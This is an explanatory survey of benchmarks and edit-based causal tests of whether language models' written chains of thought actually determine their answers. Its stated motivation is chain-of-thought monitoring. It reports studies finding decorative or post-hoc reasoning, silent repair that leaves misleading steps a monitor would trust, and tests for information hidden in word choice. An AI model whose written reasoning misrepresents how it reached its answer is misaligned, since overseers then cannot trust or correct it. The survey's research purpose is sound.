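# Benchmarks with explicit intermediate steps for causal tests of reasoning in language models

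## What a causal test of written reasoning requires

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It usually does better on a hard question if it writes out some working, called a chain of thought, before answering. Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well), to write a long chain of thought before answering. A benchmark is a set of problems with a fixed way of scoring a model's work on them. Many reasoning benchmarks score only the final answer. Others also make the steps explicit, so an experimenter can change one step and see what happens to the answer.

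The main reason to test written reasoning causally is oversight. If a chain of thought fairly records how a model reached its answer, a person or a second program can read it and catch errors or bad plans early. Researchers call this chain-of-thought monitoring. Jia and Mu (2026) state in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that such monitoring is informative only if the chain shapes the output.

A model's answer often seems not to depend on its written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes a typical failure, in which someone adds a misleading hint to the question and the model's answer changes to match it, but the chain of thought stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several experiments with similar results, along with findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when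 the model cannot do the task without it.

### Why agreement proves little

A model is self-consistent if its steps always imply the answer it gives, but this does not show that the answer depends on the steps. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the Chain* that the model could have reached the same answer by a shortcut from the question. Because the question influences both the steps and the answer, a model that is good at producing each will produce matching pairs whether or not it uses the steps to reach the answer.

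For a question X, written steps M and answer Y, Jia, Benton and Easley break faithful reasoning into three properties. The steps are sufficient if H(Y | M), the uncertainty about the answer that remains given only the steps, is low. They are complete if I(X; Y | M) is close to zero, meaning that the question adds almost no information about the answer once the steps are known. They are necessary if changing them changes the answer. A chain of thought can be sufficient and still play no part in producing the answer, like working that a student adds after copying the result from the back of the book. Testing necessity therefore requires altering the steps, because transcripts alone cannot establish it.

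### Two routes from question to answer

The causal graph has three points, the question (X), the written steps (M) and the answer (Y), connected by three arrows. One arrow runs from X to M because the model writes its steps in response to the question. Another runs from M to Y and represents any use the model makes of those steps. The third runs directly from X to Y because the model can still read the question when it writes its answer, and nothing in the ordinary design of a language model prevents it from working from the question again. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) applied this graph to chains of thought, with the steps as the mediator, the variable through which one thing affects another. A bypass occurs when a model computes its answer along the direct arrow and ignores the steps.

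An intervention sets a variable from outside instead of letting it take its usual value. Here the experimenter replaces a step in the model's written reasoning, keeps the question unchanged and lets the model continue.

The standard definitions of direct and indirect effects come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001). Let x be the original question and x′ an altered one. M(x) is the steps the model writes for x, and Y(x, m) is its answer to x when the written steps are m. E is an average over problems. For answers that are not numbers, Y can be a score, such as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

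- Total effect: E[Y(x′, M(x′))] − E[Y(x, M(x))]. The question changes and everything follows.
- Natural direct effect: E[Y(x′, M(x))] − E[Y(x, M(x))]. The question changes but the old steps stay.
- Natural indirect effect: E[Y(x, M(x′))] − E[Y(x, M(x))]. The question stays, and the model gets the steps that belong to the other question.

There is also a controlled direct effect, in which the experimenter fixes the steps at some chosen m while changing the question. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding variables constant cannot remove the direct effect. Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because one would have to observe the same patient both treated and untreated. They are easier to measure in language models, since an experimenter can run the same model on the same question as often as necessary, with the randomness switched off.

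Paul and colleagues give an example in which the original question is whether the god Poseidon is similar to Vulcan, and the altered question is whether Poseidon is similar to Neptune. The reasoning for the Neptune question concludes that the two gods share their roles. If a model reads the Vulcan question followed by the Neptune reasoning and changes its answer, the reasoning text caused the change.

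Both the direct route and the route through the written reasoning matter in practice. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measured the natural direct and indirect effects of planting hints in questions. The direct effect was typically larger for a metadata hint, while the indirect effect was generally larger for a hint made of black squares, though results differed between models.

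### A bill with one number changed

A question lists three prices from a restaurant bill (pasta at 12 euros, soup at 7 and cake at 5) and asks for the total. The model writes "pasta and soup: 19", then "still to add: cake, 5", and answers 24. An experimenter then changes the 19 to 29, deletes the answer 24 and lets the model continue from there, leaving the prices in the question unchanged.

A model answers 34 if it uses the written subtotal and 24 if it adds the three prices again. If it answers 31, the edit had some effect, but not the one the new subtotal implies.

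In the same example, a model would also have written 29 if the pasta had cost 22, so the edit measures a natural indirect effect. For the model that uses the subtotal, this effect is 34 − 24 = 10. Its natural direct effect, measured with the pasta at 22 in the question and the old 19 in the steps, is 24 − 24 = 0. For the model that adds the prices again, the indirect effect is 0 and the direct effect is 10. The total effect is 10 for both, so testing on unedited bills, however many, could not distinguish the two models.

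There is a complication. A model might read the 29, notice that 12 and 7 do not make 29, correct the line and answer 24. This is repair, and judging by the final number it looks exactly like bypass. Jia and Mu tried to separate the two by having another language model read the continuations. Among the continuations that had not followed the inserted error, the share that this judge labelled as silent bypass ran from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how they worded its instructions. The split between following the error and not following it is much firmer. (Repair is also what a customer would want, so an answer of 24 is no mark against the model. It only means that the subtotal did not determine the total.)

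Even an answer of 34 shows only that the model's answer depends on the text in its context. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) calls this contextual faithfulness and distinguishes it from parametric faithfulness, which is whether the steps reflect what the model's parameters hold. An inserted mistake may divert a model from the reasoning it would otherwise have used. Editing the steps can therefore test only the narrower property of causal faithfulness, meaning that the answer depends on the written steps.

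### Controlled environments and structured steps

A controlled reasoning environment combines a problem generator, which sets the problem and its difficulty, with a simulator, which checks the moves. In *PuzzlePlex* (2025), for instance, a generator creates random instances of each puzzle and adjusts the difficulty by changing the puzzle's size. The simulators that Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) built for *The Illusion of Thinking* execute a proposed solution move by move and record the first move that fails.

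Structured steps are intermediate steps in a fixed format, such as a checklist, a query or an execution trace, from which the answer follows by a known rule C, called the answer rule. In the bill example, C adds the subtotal and the remaining item. Because C is known, every edit M* has a known target answer, C(M*).

A task can have a controlled environment without structured steps. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) use 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty, and their environment can check a claim such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9". But the models write free prose, so the researchers need a pipeline, partly run by language models, to extract the claims. If someone altered one sentence of that prose, it would be unclear what should follow, because the same claim may appear elsewhere in the text or the rules of the puzzle may still force the original solution.

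Conversely, in one task that Somov and colleagues use, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking rubric items true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. Changing one item from true to false should therefore lower the grade by one. But the student answers come from a fixed collection, and there is no generator to make them harder. The god question from Paul and colleagues has neither a predictable change in the answer when a step is edited nor a generator for harder versions.

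*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) uses generated chains of two to six lookups over facts about invented names, and the model writes the result of each lookup on a numbered line. The length of the chain sets the difficulty, and changing a line leads to a different final name, which can be computed.

Structured steps matter more for a causal test than a simulator does. A simulator can detect an illegal move, but that does not determine what the answer should be after a sentence is edited.

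### Eight requirements

An edit has a clear interpretation only if the benchmark and the test procedure meet the eight conditions below. Each one rules out a particular misreading.

1. A program must be able to parse the steps. Free-form reasoning repeats itself and contains a good deal of filler, so an edit may change a phrase that never mattered, or one of two copies of a number. The unchanged answer then looks like bypass. Parsing the answer matters too. Jia and Mu had people check 35 continuations on hard reasoning tasks that their scoring rule had marked as following the error, and the annotators read 40% of them as bypass. The rule had mis-scored answers that were words or option letters. A strict format has a cost of its own, since runs that break it drop out. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane required the exact format and a correct answer, which left 224 of 250 runs for the larger of their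 two models and 120 of 250 for the smaller.

2. There must be a known answer rule that gives one target answer per edit. Without a target, any change in the answer counts as evidence that the model used the step, including changes that come from plain confusion. Paul and colleagues, for example, measure the indirect effect as a fall in accuracy. This shows that the reasoning text had some influence, but it does not show that the content of a particular step reached the answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane therefore count a switch to the predicted answer separately from a mere disruption.

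3. The experimenter must state what happens to the later steps. One option is to cut them, as Jia and Mu do, and as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also describes. Another is to recompute them so that they agree with the edit. The remaining option is to leave them as they were, in contradiction to the edited step. In *C2-Faith* (2026) one step changes and all the others stay, which suits that benchmark, because its purpose is to see whether language models acting as judges can spot the fault. It would not suit a test of the model's own answer. On the bill, a surviving line "19 + 5 = 24" would let the model copy the old total from its steps, and the experimenter would wrongly put the result down to the question. Earlier steps can interfere in a similar way. For that reason the method in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) tests a step both with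 the preceding steps intact and with altered numbers in them.

4. Someone must measure or block the direct route from question to answer. The simplest measurement is to ask for the answer without any steps. Somov and colleagues did this for fact-checking claims and found an average accuracy of 82%, so on that task correct answers accompanied by sensible steps are weak evidence that the steps did anything. The direct route is an even bigger problem for correction edits, which replace a wrong step with the right one. Had the model written 18 for pasta and soup, a corrected 19 would imply 24, but so do the prices in the question. A model that ignored the correction and added again would appear to have followed it. A counterfactual edit, which turns a right step into a wrong one, avoids this, since the question does not lead to 34. As for blocking, Pearl's example is a rule against asking job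 applicants their sex, which closes the direct path from sex to hiring if the employer has no other indication of it. Jia and colleagues (Jia, Benton and Easley, not Jia and Mu) do something comparable inside the model: they mask its attention so that the answer tokens have no direct access to the question, and measure how far the probabilities of the answers shift. They found the size of that shift hard to interpret when the model was already nearly certain of its answer.

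5. The answer space must be large enough to make chance hits rare. With only "supported" and "refuted" available, every change of answer is a change to the target, and the distinction between use and disruption disappears. Four options are not much better. A model that the edit merely knocks off its first choice, and that then picks at random among the other three, lands on the target a third of the time. Totals on a bill are safer, and so are names from a long invented list.

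6. The model must be able to carry out the answer rule. If it cannot add 29 and 5, a wrong total is no evidence about whether it used the 29. Somov and colleagues address this by giving the model a tool that computes C, so that the model only has to pass on the edited steps. Failures that vanish with the tool may have been failures of calculation. Many experimenters also keep only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit. This removes a lot of noise, but it changes the sample: Jia and Mu kept 7,691 of 11,390 questions and lost proportionally more of the hard ones, which they think probably over-selects questions near the limit of the model's ability.

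7. There must be control edits that should change nothing. On the bill, rewording "pasta and soup: 19" as "first two items: 19" should leave the total at 24. If it does not, the model is reacting to the tampering, or to small changes of wording, and part of the apparent effect of the real edit has the same cause. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane ran controls of this sort for activation patching, which copies a model's internal activations from one run into another. When they placed the copied activations at a random, unrelated position, the larger model still gave the target answer in 8.9% to 12.5% of cases. When they inserted them after the model had already answered, the figure was zero, as it had to be.

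8. The instances must be fresh, and someone must have checked that they are solvable. A model may have met a published puzzle in training, and a remembered answer is one more direct route. This is a reason to generate new problems from the same puzzle families, as the benchmark in *REPOT* (2026) does, instead of reusing published ones. Generated problems can be faulty, however, and a model that fails an impossible puzzle has shown nothing about its reasoning. The generator behind *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) solves every puzzle by brute force first and regenerates those with no solution or with more than 50. In a causal test the edited version has to be solvable too. If an edit sends a chain of lookups to a new name, the question must contain facts about that name, or the chain stops there. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane include such facts for every edit and had a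 program recompute the answers from the finished text, with all 1,000 checks passing.

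## Free-form reasoning text: what edits show when steps have no fixed form

Models mostly reason in ordinary prose, without numbered lines or an answer rule, so the early causal tests edited prose. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed four such tests and ran them on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly with a model of 175 billion parameters. Far stronger models have since replaced the ones they used, and their percentages are out of date, but researchers still use their test designs.

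### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and blanking

In the early-answering test, experimenters cut the chain of thought after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. If the answer after one sentence matches the answer after the whole chain, the later sentences probably didn't affect it. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc when the model writes it after the conclusion is fixed. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. A more recent study, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used probes of the model's internal state to look for the same gap between settling on an answer and stating it. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the internal commitment to an answer and the answer's appearance in the text coincided on only 61.9% of steps.

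For the mistake test, a second language model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error, and the original model continued from there. If the answer changes, it probably depends on the chain. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order as in the previous test. That order had little to do with how much the chain improved accuracy, so a chain can evidently change answers without making them better. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from Chinese civil service exams, ranked second to AQuA in both tests, even though writing out the reasoning raised accuracy on it by only one percentage point.

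The other two tests check whether the chain helps the model in ways a reader could not see. Extra text gives a model more computation before it answers, whatever the words are, so Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain with dots of up to the same length, and accuracy did not rise. A model might also hide information in its choice of words. They tested this by having a language model paraphrase the chain without seeing the question, which hardly changed accuracy.

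Both of those results concern accuracy over a whole task. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* describes a later test that uses the dots to judge single answers. The experimenter replaces the chain with one "..." and counts the chain as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. A model that could have reached the answer with or without its chain fails this test even if it did use the chain.

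Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their chains. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. They repeated the comparison on sums of 2 to 16 numbers, where they could set the difficulty, and the chain mattered less for larger models and for easier sums.

An example from Lanham and colleagues shows how multiple choice can distort the result of an edit. The question states that 30% of a fictional population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. After an edit changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. They describe this as picking the closest option, though 7.2% is slightly closer. If the model had picked 7.2%, the test would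 have counted the answer as unchanged even though the model had used the edited sentence.

### What an edited sentence implies

An edited arithmetic step at least implies some number, but an edited sentence in other prose may not imply any particular answer. Suppose a model must decide whether this restaurant review is positive or negative: "The soup was cold, but the waiter was kind and the cake was superb." The model writes, "The soup is a complaint. The service gets praise. The cake gets strong praise. Overall, positive." An experimenter changes its second sentence to "The service gets criticism", cuts everything after it and lets the model continue.

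The text now contains two complaints, and the model will probably add that the cake gets strong praise. Someone who cares about dessert could still call the review positive. No rule determines how much the service should count, so both "positive" and "negative" are reasonable answers, and neither shows whether the model used the edited sentence.

Researchers usually use a judge model for this problem. The judge must decide which answer the edited text supports and whether the continuation builds on that text. If the tested model writes "the waiter was kind, though", the judge must decide whether that corrects the edit or returns to the review. It must also check that the final answer fits the reasoning before it. The judge can get any of these decisions wrong, but an experimenter can make them easier by choosing an edit that clearly supports one answer.

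### A flawed argument in place of a flawed step

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserts a whole argument for one specific wrong answer. Its 7,186 problems cover seven tasks, and OpenAI's o3 model wrote a flawed argument for each problem. GPT-5 screened the original 8,499 problems and removed 1,313 whose arguments were too obvious, incoherent or insufficient to lead a reader to a single wrong answer. Eight graduate students then checked random samples, with two students per item, and agreed on 85.5% of the items.

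Han and colleagues insert the argument directly after the marker that opens the model's thinking, where its own reasoning would begin, and the model continues from there. They compare this run with one in which the model reasons without the inserted argument. They keep only the pairs in which the argument supports a different answer from the model's own reasoning, because otherwise an unchanged answer would not show whether the argument had any effect.

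A judge model (o3 again) then reads off the stance of each part, meaning the answer that the part supports. It looks at the reasoning, any explanation and the final answer. Han and colleagues count a pair as faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Stance consistency: in both runs, each part keeps the stance of what came before it, or points out what was wrong there. After the insertion, this includes the step from the inserted argument to the model's own continuation.
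- Causal influence: the insertion changes the stance of the reasoning or of the answer. With S for stance, r and a for the reasoning and answer in the ordinary run, and r_new and a′ for those after the insertion, this means S(r_new) ≠ S(r) or S(a′) ≠ S(a).

The judge's labels closely matched those of human annotators. It scored 0.952 out of 1 on F1, a standard accuracy measure, for stances, and was right 93.8% of the time about whether a passage identified a flaw.

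Across twelve open reasoning models, 49.7% of the pairs were unfaithful. The share of faithful pairs ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. Model size did not explain this range, since the larger Qwen3 model scored far above the smaller one, but the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models scored below the smaller one. The share of faithful pairs varied just as widely between tasks.

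| Task | Faithful pairs | Problems where the argument opposed the model's own stance |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 24.2% | 63% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 28.1% | 87% |
| Context understanding | 51.7% | 91% |
| Table reasoning | 57.9% | 75% |
| Paper review | 58.0% | 47% |
| Logical reasoning | 58.3% | 74% |
| Legal decision | 70.2% | 75% |

Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion. The gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small often dropped the inserted argument at once without saying what was wrong with it. In Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 models, the inconsistency more often appeared later, between the continued reasoning and the explanation or answer. Han and colleagues think models do badly on mathematics and code because an error there has to be corrected before the end, and models often correct it without saying so. Legal questions, by contrast, allow more than one defensible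 line of reasoning.

The definition itself probably contributes to the low scores. If a model openly identifies the flaw, returns to its original reasoning and gives its original answer, it is consistent, but neither stance has changed. It therefore fails the causal influence condition, and the pair counts as unfaithful. Such cases are unlikely to make up most of the 49.7%, since inconsistency was the more common failure, but they mean that the figure does not measure how often models ignore the reasoning.

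Training also affected the score. In each of two small model families, Han and colleagues compared versions that share an architecture and most of their initial training. Fine-tuning on worked examples changed the score little, from 59.3% to 60.1% for MiMo-7B and from 65.9% to 61.4% for Olmo-3-7B. Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered it to 46.3% and 50.9%, respectively. They suspect that rewards for format and a correct final answer leave a model free to write reasoning that does not fit the answer. A model that learns to get answers right may also learn to reject bad arguments, which would lower the score too.

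### From the thinking draft to the answer

A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, or thinking draft, and then often gives a short explanation in its reply before the answer. A step in the draft may fail to influence the rest of the draft, or the draft may fail to influence the reply. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) test for these two failures separately on six open models in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*.

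The step inserted into the draft restates the answer options incorrectly. In one version, the labels shift by one, so the old option A becomes B. A draft that was heading for A should then conclude B, so even free text has something close to a target answer. In another version, the step adds a mistake to the option the model had favoured, and the model should then choose any other option. A judge labels the continuation as explicitly correcting the step or following it. A correction counts as faithful if the draft keeps its original conclusion, and following counts as faithful if the conclusion changes as the step implies.

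On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models were faithful in 45.5% to 58.1% of cases on average. The wording of the inserted step made a large difference. QwQ-32B responded faithfully to the relabelled options 40.4% of the time when the step read as an ordinary continuation, and 68.8% when it read as a change of mind. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model may pay little attention to an ordinary step and continue its earlier reasoning, whereas a sign of backtracking makes it reconsider. If so, measured faithfulness depends partly on how conspicuous the edit is.

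The test of the link from draft to reply changes the draft's conclusion and compares the final answer with the new one. Sometimes the edit adds only a bare statement that another option is correct, and sometimes it includes a plausible argument for that option, written by GPT-4o mini. QwQ-32B's answer matched the altered conclusion in only 19.5% of GPQA cases and 13.4% of cases on a set of simpler factual questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Ignoring the new conclusion is often sensible, because a bare "the correct answer is C" after pages of argument for A gives no reason to switch. On GPQA, the 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 followed the bare statement 17.4% of the time, against 42.8% when an argument came with it.

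Xiong and colleagues also make the model answer immediately, without an explanation, and check whether its answer stays the same. On GPQA, most models' answers changed in roughly 30% of cases or more, so some of the reasoning happens in the explanation, where someone monitoring only the draft would miss it. Xiong and colleagues call agreement between the two answers "draft reliance", but a model could score perfectly without using the draft, by working out the same answer from the question both times. QwQ-32B had the highest score on GPQA, 83.8%, even though it mostly disregarded the altered conclusions.

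### Deleting one sentence at a time

A simpler experiment is to remove a sentence from the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) do this for 16 models in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, including closed models available only through a paid interface. An earlier version of the paper, with 13 models, was titled *The illusion of reasoning* (2026). The necessity of a chain is the share of its sentences whose removal changes the answer. Its sufficiency is the share of its sentences that, shown alone, still produce the original answer. The combined score, necessity × (1 − sufficiency), is highest when removing any sentence changes the answer and no sentence produces the original answer alone.

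For many models, removing any one sentence of the reasoning almost never changed the answer. Removing a sentence changed GPT-5.4's verdict on the sentiment of film reviews 0.1% of the time. On 486 medical questions, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its answer after fewer than 2% of removals. OpenAI's o4-mini was at the other extreme on the same film reviews, with 88.3% necessity (the share of removals that changed the answer) and 1.6% sufficiency.

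Basu and Chakraborty sort the results into three modes. They call reasoning genuine if the chain raises accuracy and single steps matter, decorative if neither is true, and scaffolding if the chain raises accuracy but no single step matters. Kimi-K2.5 showed scaffolding on school mathematics, where the chain raised accuracy by 94 percentage points and necessity was about 1%.

Some of these numbers are hard to believe as measurements of reasoning. A film review in this test is either positive or negative, so a model that guessed would recover its original answer about half the time. A sufficiency of 1.6% suggests that o4-mini usually gave neither label when given a single sentence, and by the paper's formula an unreadable answer after a deletion would count as a change. Kimi-K2.5's results have a similar problem. Guessing would have scored about 50%, but without a chain the model got 0% of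 the film reviews right under three differently worded prompts, which Basu and Chakraborty take as proof that it cannot work without reasoning.

Basu and Chakraborty assume that a closed model treats the shortened text as its own reasoning, and they call this assumption the key limitation of their causal claim. Han and colleagues fed reasoning back to closed models over several turns and found that the models often mistook it for the user's writing.

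Their main conclusion is that reinforcement learning makes models depend on their steps, which seems to contradict Han and colleagues. The evidence for it is weaker because it comes from comparing different models from the same company, whereas Han and colleagues compare versions of one model. Grok-4's reasoning mode is counted as not trained by reinforcement learning, although xAI has not disclosed how it trained the model. That classification is based on the same behaviour it is supposed to explain. The DeepSeek-R1 models of 32 and 70 billion parameters are counted as trained by reinforcement learning, but Han and colleagues list R1 models of these sizes as distilled, meaning that they learned from the outputs of a larger model.

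Both results could still be right, because a model might depend on its own steps and also reject a bad argument inserted by someone else. Xiong and colleagues compare the distilled 32-billion R1 model with Skywork-OR1, which is the same model after further reinforcement learning. On GPQA, the two were about equally faithful within the draft (55.9% and 57.8%), but agreement with an altered conclusion fell from 40.8% to 29.9%. On the MMLU questions, agreement fell from 81.8% to 49.6%. Reinforcement learning seems to make models less likely to accept an inserted conclusion, but it is still unclear whether it makes them use their own steps more or less.

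### Steps that repeat each other

A model can use a sentence even when the sentence is unnecessary. In the restaurant bill example, suppose the model writes, "Pasta and soup come to 19. So that's 19 so far. The cake is another 5," and gets its total by reading whichever subtotal it finds. If an experimenter deletes either of the first two sentences, the other still contains the 19, so the total doesn't change. Both sentences therefore have zero necessity, even though the model took the subtotal from its text every time.

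Changing both subtotals to 29 would show whether the model uses them, since a model that does should then answer 34. Deleting both sentences would not show this, because the model could still add up the prices. However, it is difficult to find every copy in a long draft full of restatements and double-checks.

Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy cannot explain their lowest scores. If a model has k separate lines of reasoning, each enough for the answer, then removing one step disrupts at most one of them, so they put necessity at no more than 1/k. From GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% they infer at least 1,000 separate lines of reasoning about whether a film review is positive, which would be absurd. But the inequality runs the other way. If necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1 divided by the necessity, so 0.1% allows any number up to 1,000. Two will do, as the bill shows. (None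 of this makes it likely that GPT-5.4 needed its steps. The film review is in the question, and a capable model can judge it at a glance.)

Zhao, Sun and colleagues designed the score in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* with this difficulty in mind. They change the numbers in a step slightly, stop the model right after it and measure how much the probability of the model's original final answer drops. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered as well. A step that only repeats an earlier one makes no difference in the first case but may in the second, when it is the only correct copy left. The score is the average size of the two effects:

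TTS(s) = ½ (|effect with intact context| + |effect with altered context|)

The paper calls a step decorative when its True-Thinking Score (TTS) is at most 0.005, meaning that altering the step hardly changes the probability of the answer in either setting. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. The effect is concentrated in a few steps. For a small distilled R1 model on problems from AIME, a harder competition, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Some low-scoring steps were checks of earlier work, including passages where the model appears to verify its solution.

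Pruning experiments support the ranking. When Zhao, Sun and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the steps and asked the model again, accuracy on MATH largely held, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on chains shortened this way. It kept its 88% accuracy on MATH and used 488 tokens instead of 732, a reduction of one third (the paper gives the reduction as 66%, which is about the share that remained).

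A low score is weaker evidence that a step was unused, especially early in a chain. The model has to answer right after the step under test, so an early step can score low simply because the model is still far from the answer. On a ten-step problem, the probability of the right answer after step two may be tiny with or without an error in that step, even though step three might depend on it entirely. Later steps did score higher on average, as one would expect from either this effect or real differences in use. The authors acknowledge that their method may miss some causal paths.

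### Repair

A model that corrects for an inserted error gives the same answer as one that never used the step, but the two models may write different text. Here are four ways a model could continue after an experimenter changes the subtotal for pasta and soup from 19 to 29.

| What the model does | What it writes next | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the edited subtotal | "29 + 5 = 34" | 34 |
| Corrects it openly | "Wait, 12 + 7 is 19, so 19 + 5 = 24" | 24 |
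| Notices the error and corrects it silently | "19 + 5 = 24" | 24 |
| Never uses the line and adds up the prices again | "19 + 5 = 24" | 24 |

A judge can identify an open correction from the text, but no judge can distinguish a silent correction from a bypass this way, because the text is identical in both cases. This may be one reason why the share of silent bypass found by Jia and Mu's judge varied so much with its instructions.

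Open correction is harmless to someone monitoring a model, since the text records the error and the reason for dropping it. The two silent cases leave a 29 in the chain that has nothing to do with the answer, which would mislead a monitor who trusted that line. Xiong and colleagues therefore count an open correction that ends in the original conclusion as faithful. They found that when a draft marked the inserted step as wrong, it usually reached the original conclusion, but when it seemed to accept the step, its conclusion often did not change to match. Under Han and colleagues' definition, the same open correction counts as unfaithful.

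The position of an error also matters. Xiong and colleagues found that errors the model accepted changed its conclusion more often near the start of a draft, and that it corrected errors more successfully near the end, where it had more earlier reasoning to fall back on. A low rate of changed answers after late errors is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores late steps, because it may have corrected the errors.

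Asking a model to repeat its corrupted reasoning tests whether it had access to the corrupted step. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini inserted errors into the reasoning of eleven leading models by changing arithmetic, flipping logic, swapping facts or deleting steps. In about a fifth of trials, the answer did not change even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning. The model could read the text in these trials, but it may have repaired the error, because a model can repeat a false statement and still reject it.

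Experimenters can also prevent open correction by demanding the answer immediately after the edited step, as Zhao, Sun and colleagues do. The model then has no room to write "wait", but it may still discount the error internally. To test this, they took cases in which a model had kept the right answer despite a corrupted step. They then shifted that step's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next word, in a direction typical of high-scoring steps. For a Qwen-2.5 reasoning model on competition problems, this turned 55.0% of the right answers into wrong ones at the most sensitive layer, compared with 4.0% for a random shift of the same size. For a Llama-3.1 model, the figures were 17.6% and 3.5%. So the model often could have used the error but didn't, and the experiment doesn't show whether it had overlooked the error or silently rejected it.

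A cleaner way to rule out repair is to insert an error that the model cannot detect. This is impossible in the bill example as long as the question includes the prices. It is not much easier with free prose about science or law, where the model can also compare an inserted claim with what it learned in training.

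## Puzzle simulators with adjustable difficulty

A short program can check every move in a puzzle against the rules, whereas a judge has to work out what an edited sentence implies when researchers edit free prose. The best-known study to use this kind of checking is *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which six Apple researchers gave reasoning models four puzzles in increasing sizes. The paper started a public argument when it came out in June 2025, and the researchers later published a revised version with replies to their critics.

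"The Illusion of Thinking" uses puzzles because results on mathematics exams were hard to interpret. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reasoning models did about as well as ordinary language models that could spend the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME exam, and their lead was larger on the 2025 exam. Either the newer exam was harder and rewarded longer reasoning, or the models had seen less of it in training. Human contestants did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which favours the second explanation. With puzzles, researchers can change the difficulty while keeping the rules the same.

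### Four puzzles and how they grow

- Tower of Hanoi: n disks of different sizes sit in a stack on the first of three pegs. The solver moves the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: n red checkers stand on the left of a line and n blue ones on the right, with one empty square between them. The two colours must change sides. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump over one checker of the other colour, and it can't go back. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves.
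- River Crossing: n actors and their n agents cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people for up to three pairs, and three people for more. Three pairs need 11 crossings.
- Blocks World: two stacks of lettered blocks must become one stack in a given order, and only the top block of a stack can move. The number of moves grows roughly in line with the number of blocks.

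The Hanoi formula follows from the puzzle's recursive solution. To move n disks, a solver moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest disk once, and moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 7 moves for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

The number of moves in Checker Jumping grows much more slowly. Each of the 2n checkers has to travel n + 1 squares, and each red checker has to pass each blue one, which takes n^2 jumps of two squares. Single slides cover the remaining 2n squares, so the total is n^2 + 2n moves, or 24 with four checkers of each colour.

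Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times on each size of each puzzle and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per run. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. For some measurements they added o3-mini and a smaller distilled version of R1. All the models date from early 2025 or slightly before. They counted a solution as correct if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if the solution was longer than necessary.

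### Accuracy and thinking near the collapse

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until near the size at which their accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, although most runs were far below the token limit. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and mild in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues interpret the drop as a limit on how far this kind of reasoning can scale. Training might instead have taught the models to stop early on problems they were unlikely to finish, and the token counts are consistent with both explanations.

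Berdoz and colleagues did not find this drop on their grid puzzles, where all four models they tested produced longer outputs at each higher level of difficulty. At the hardest level, GPT-5 solved 5.7% of puzzles and the other three solved 1% or none. But from the second-hardest level to the hardest, GPT-5's average output still grew from about 17,300 tokens to 19,900, and Kimi K2's grew from 43,800 to 61,300.

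### Checking solutions inside the reasoning

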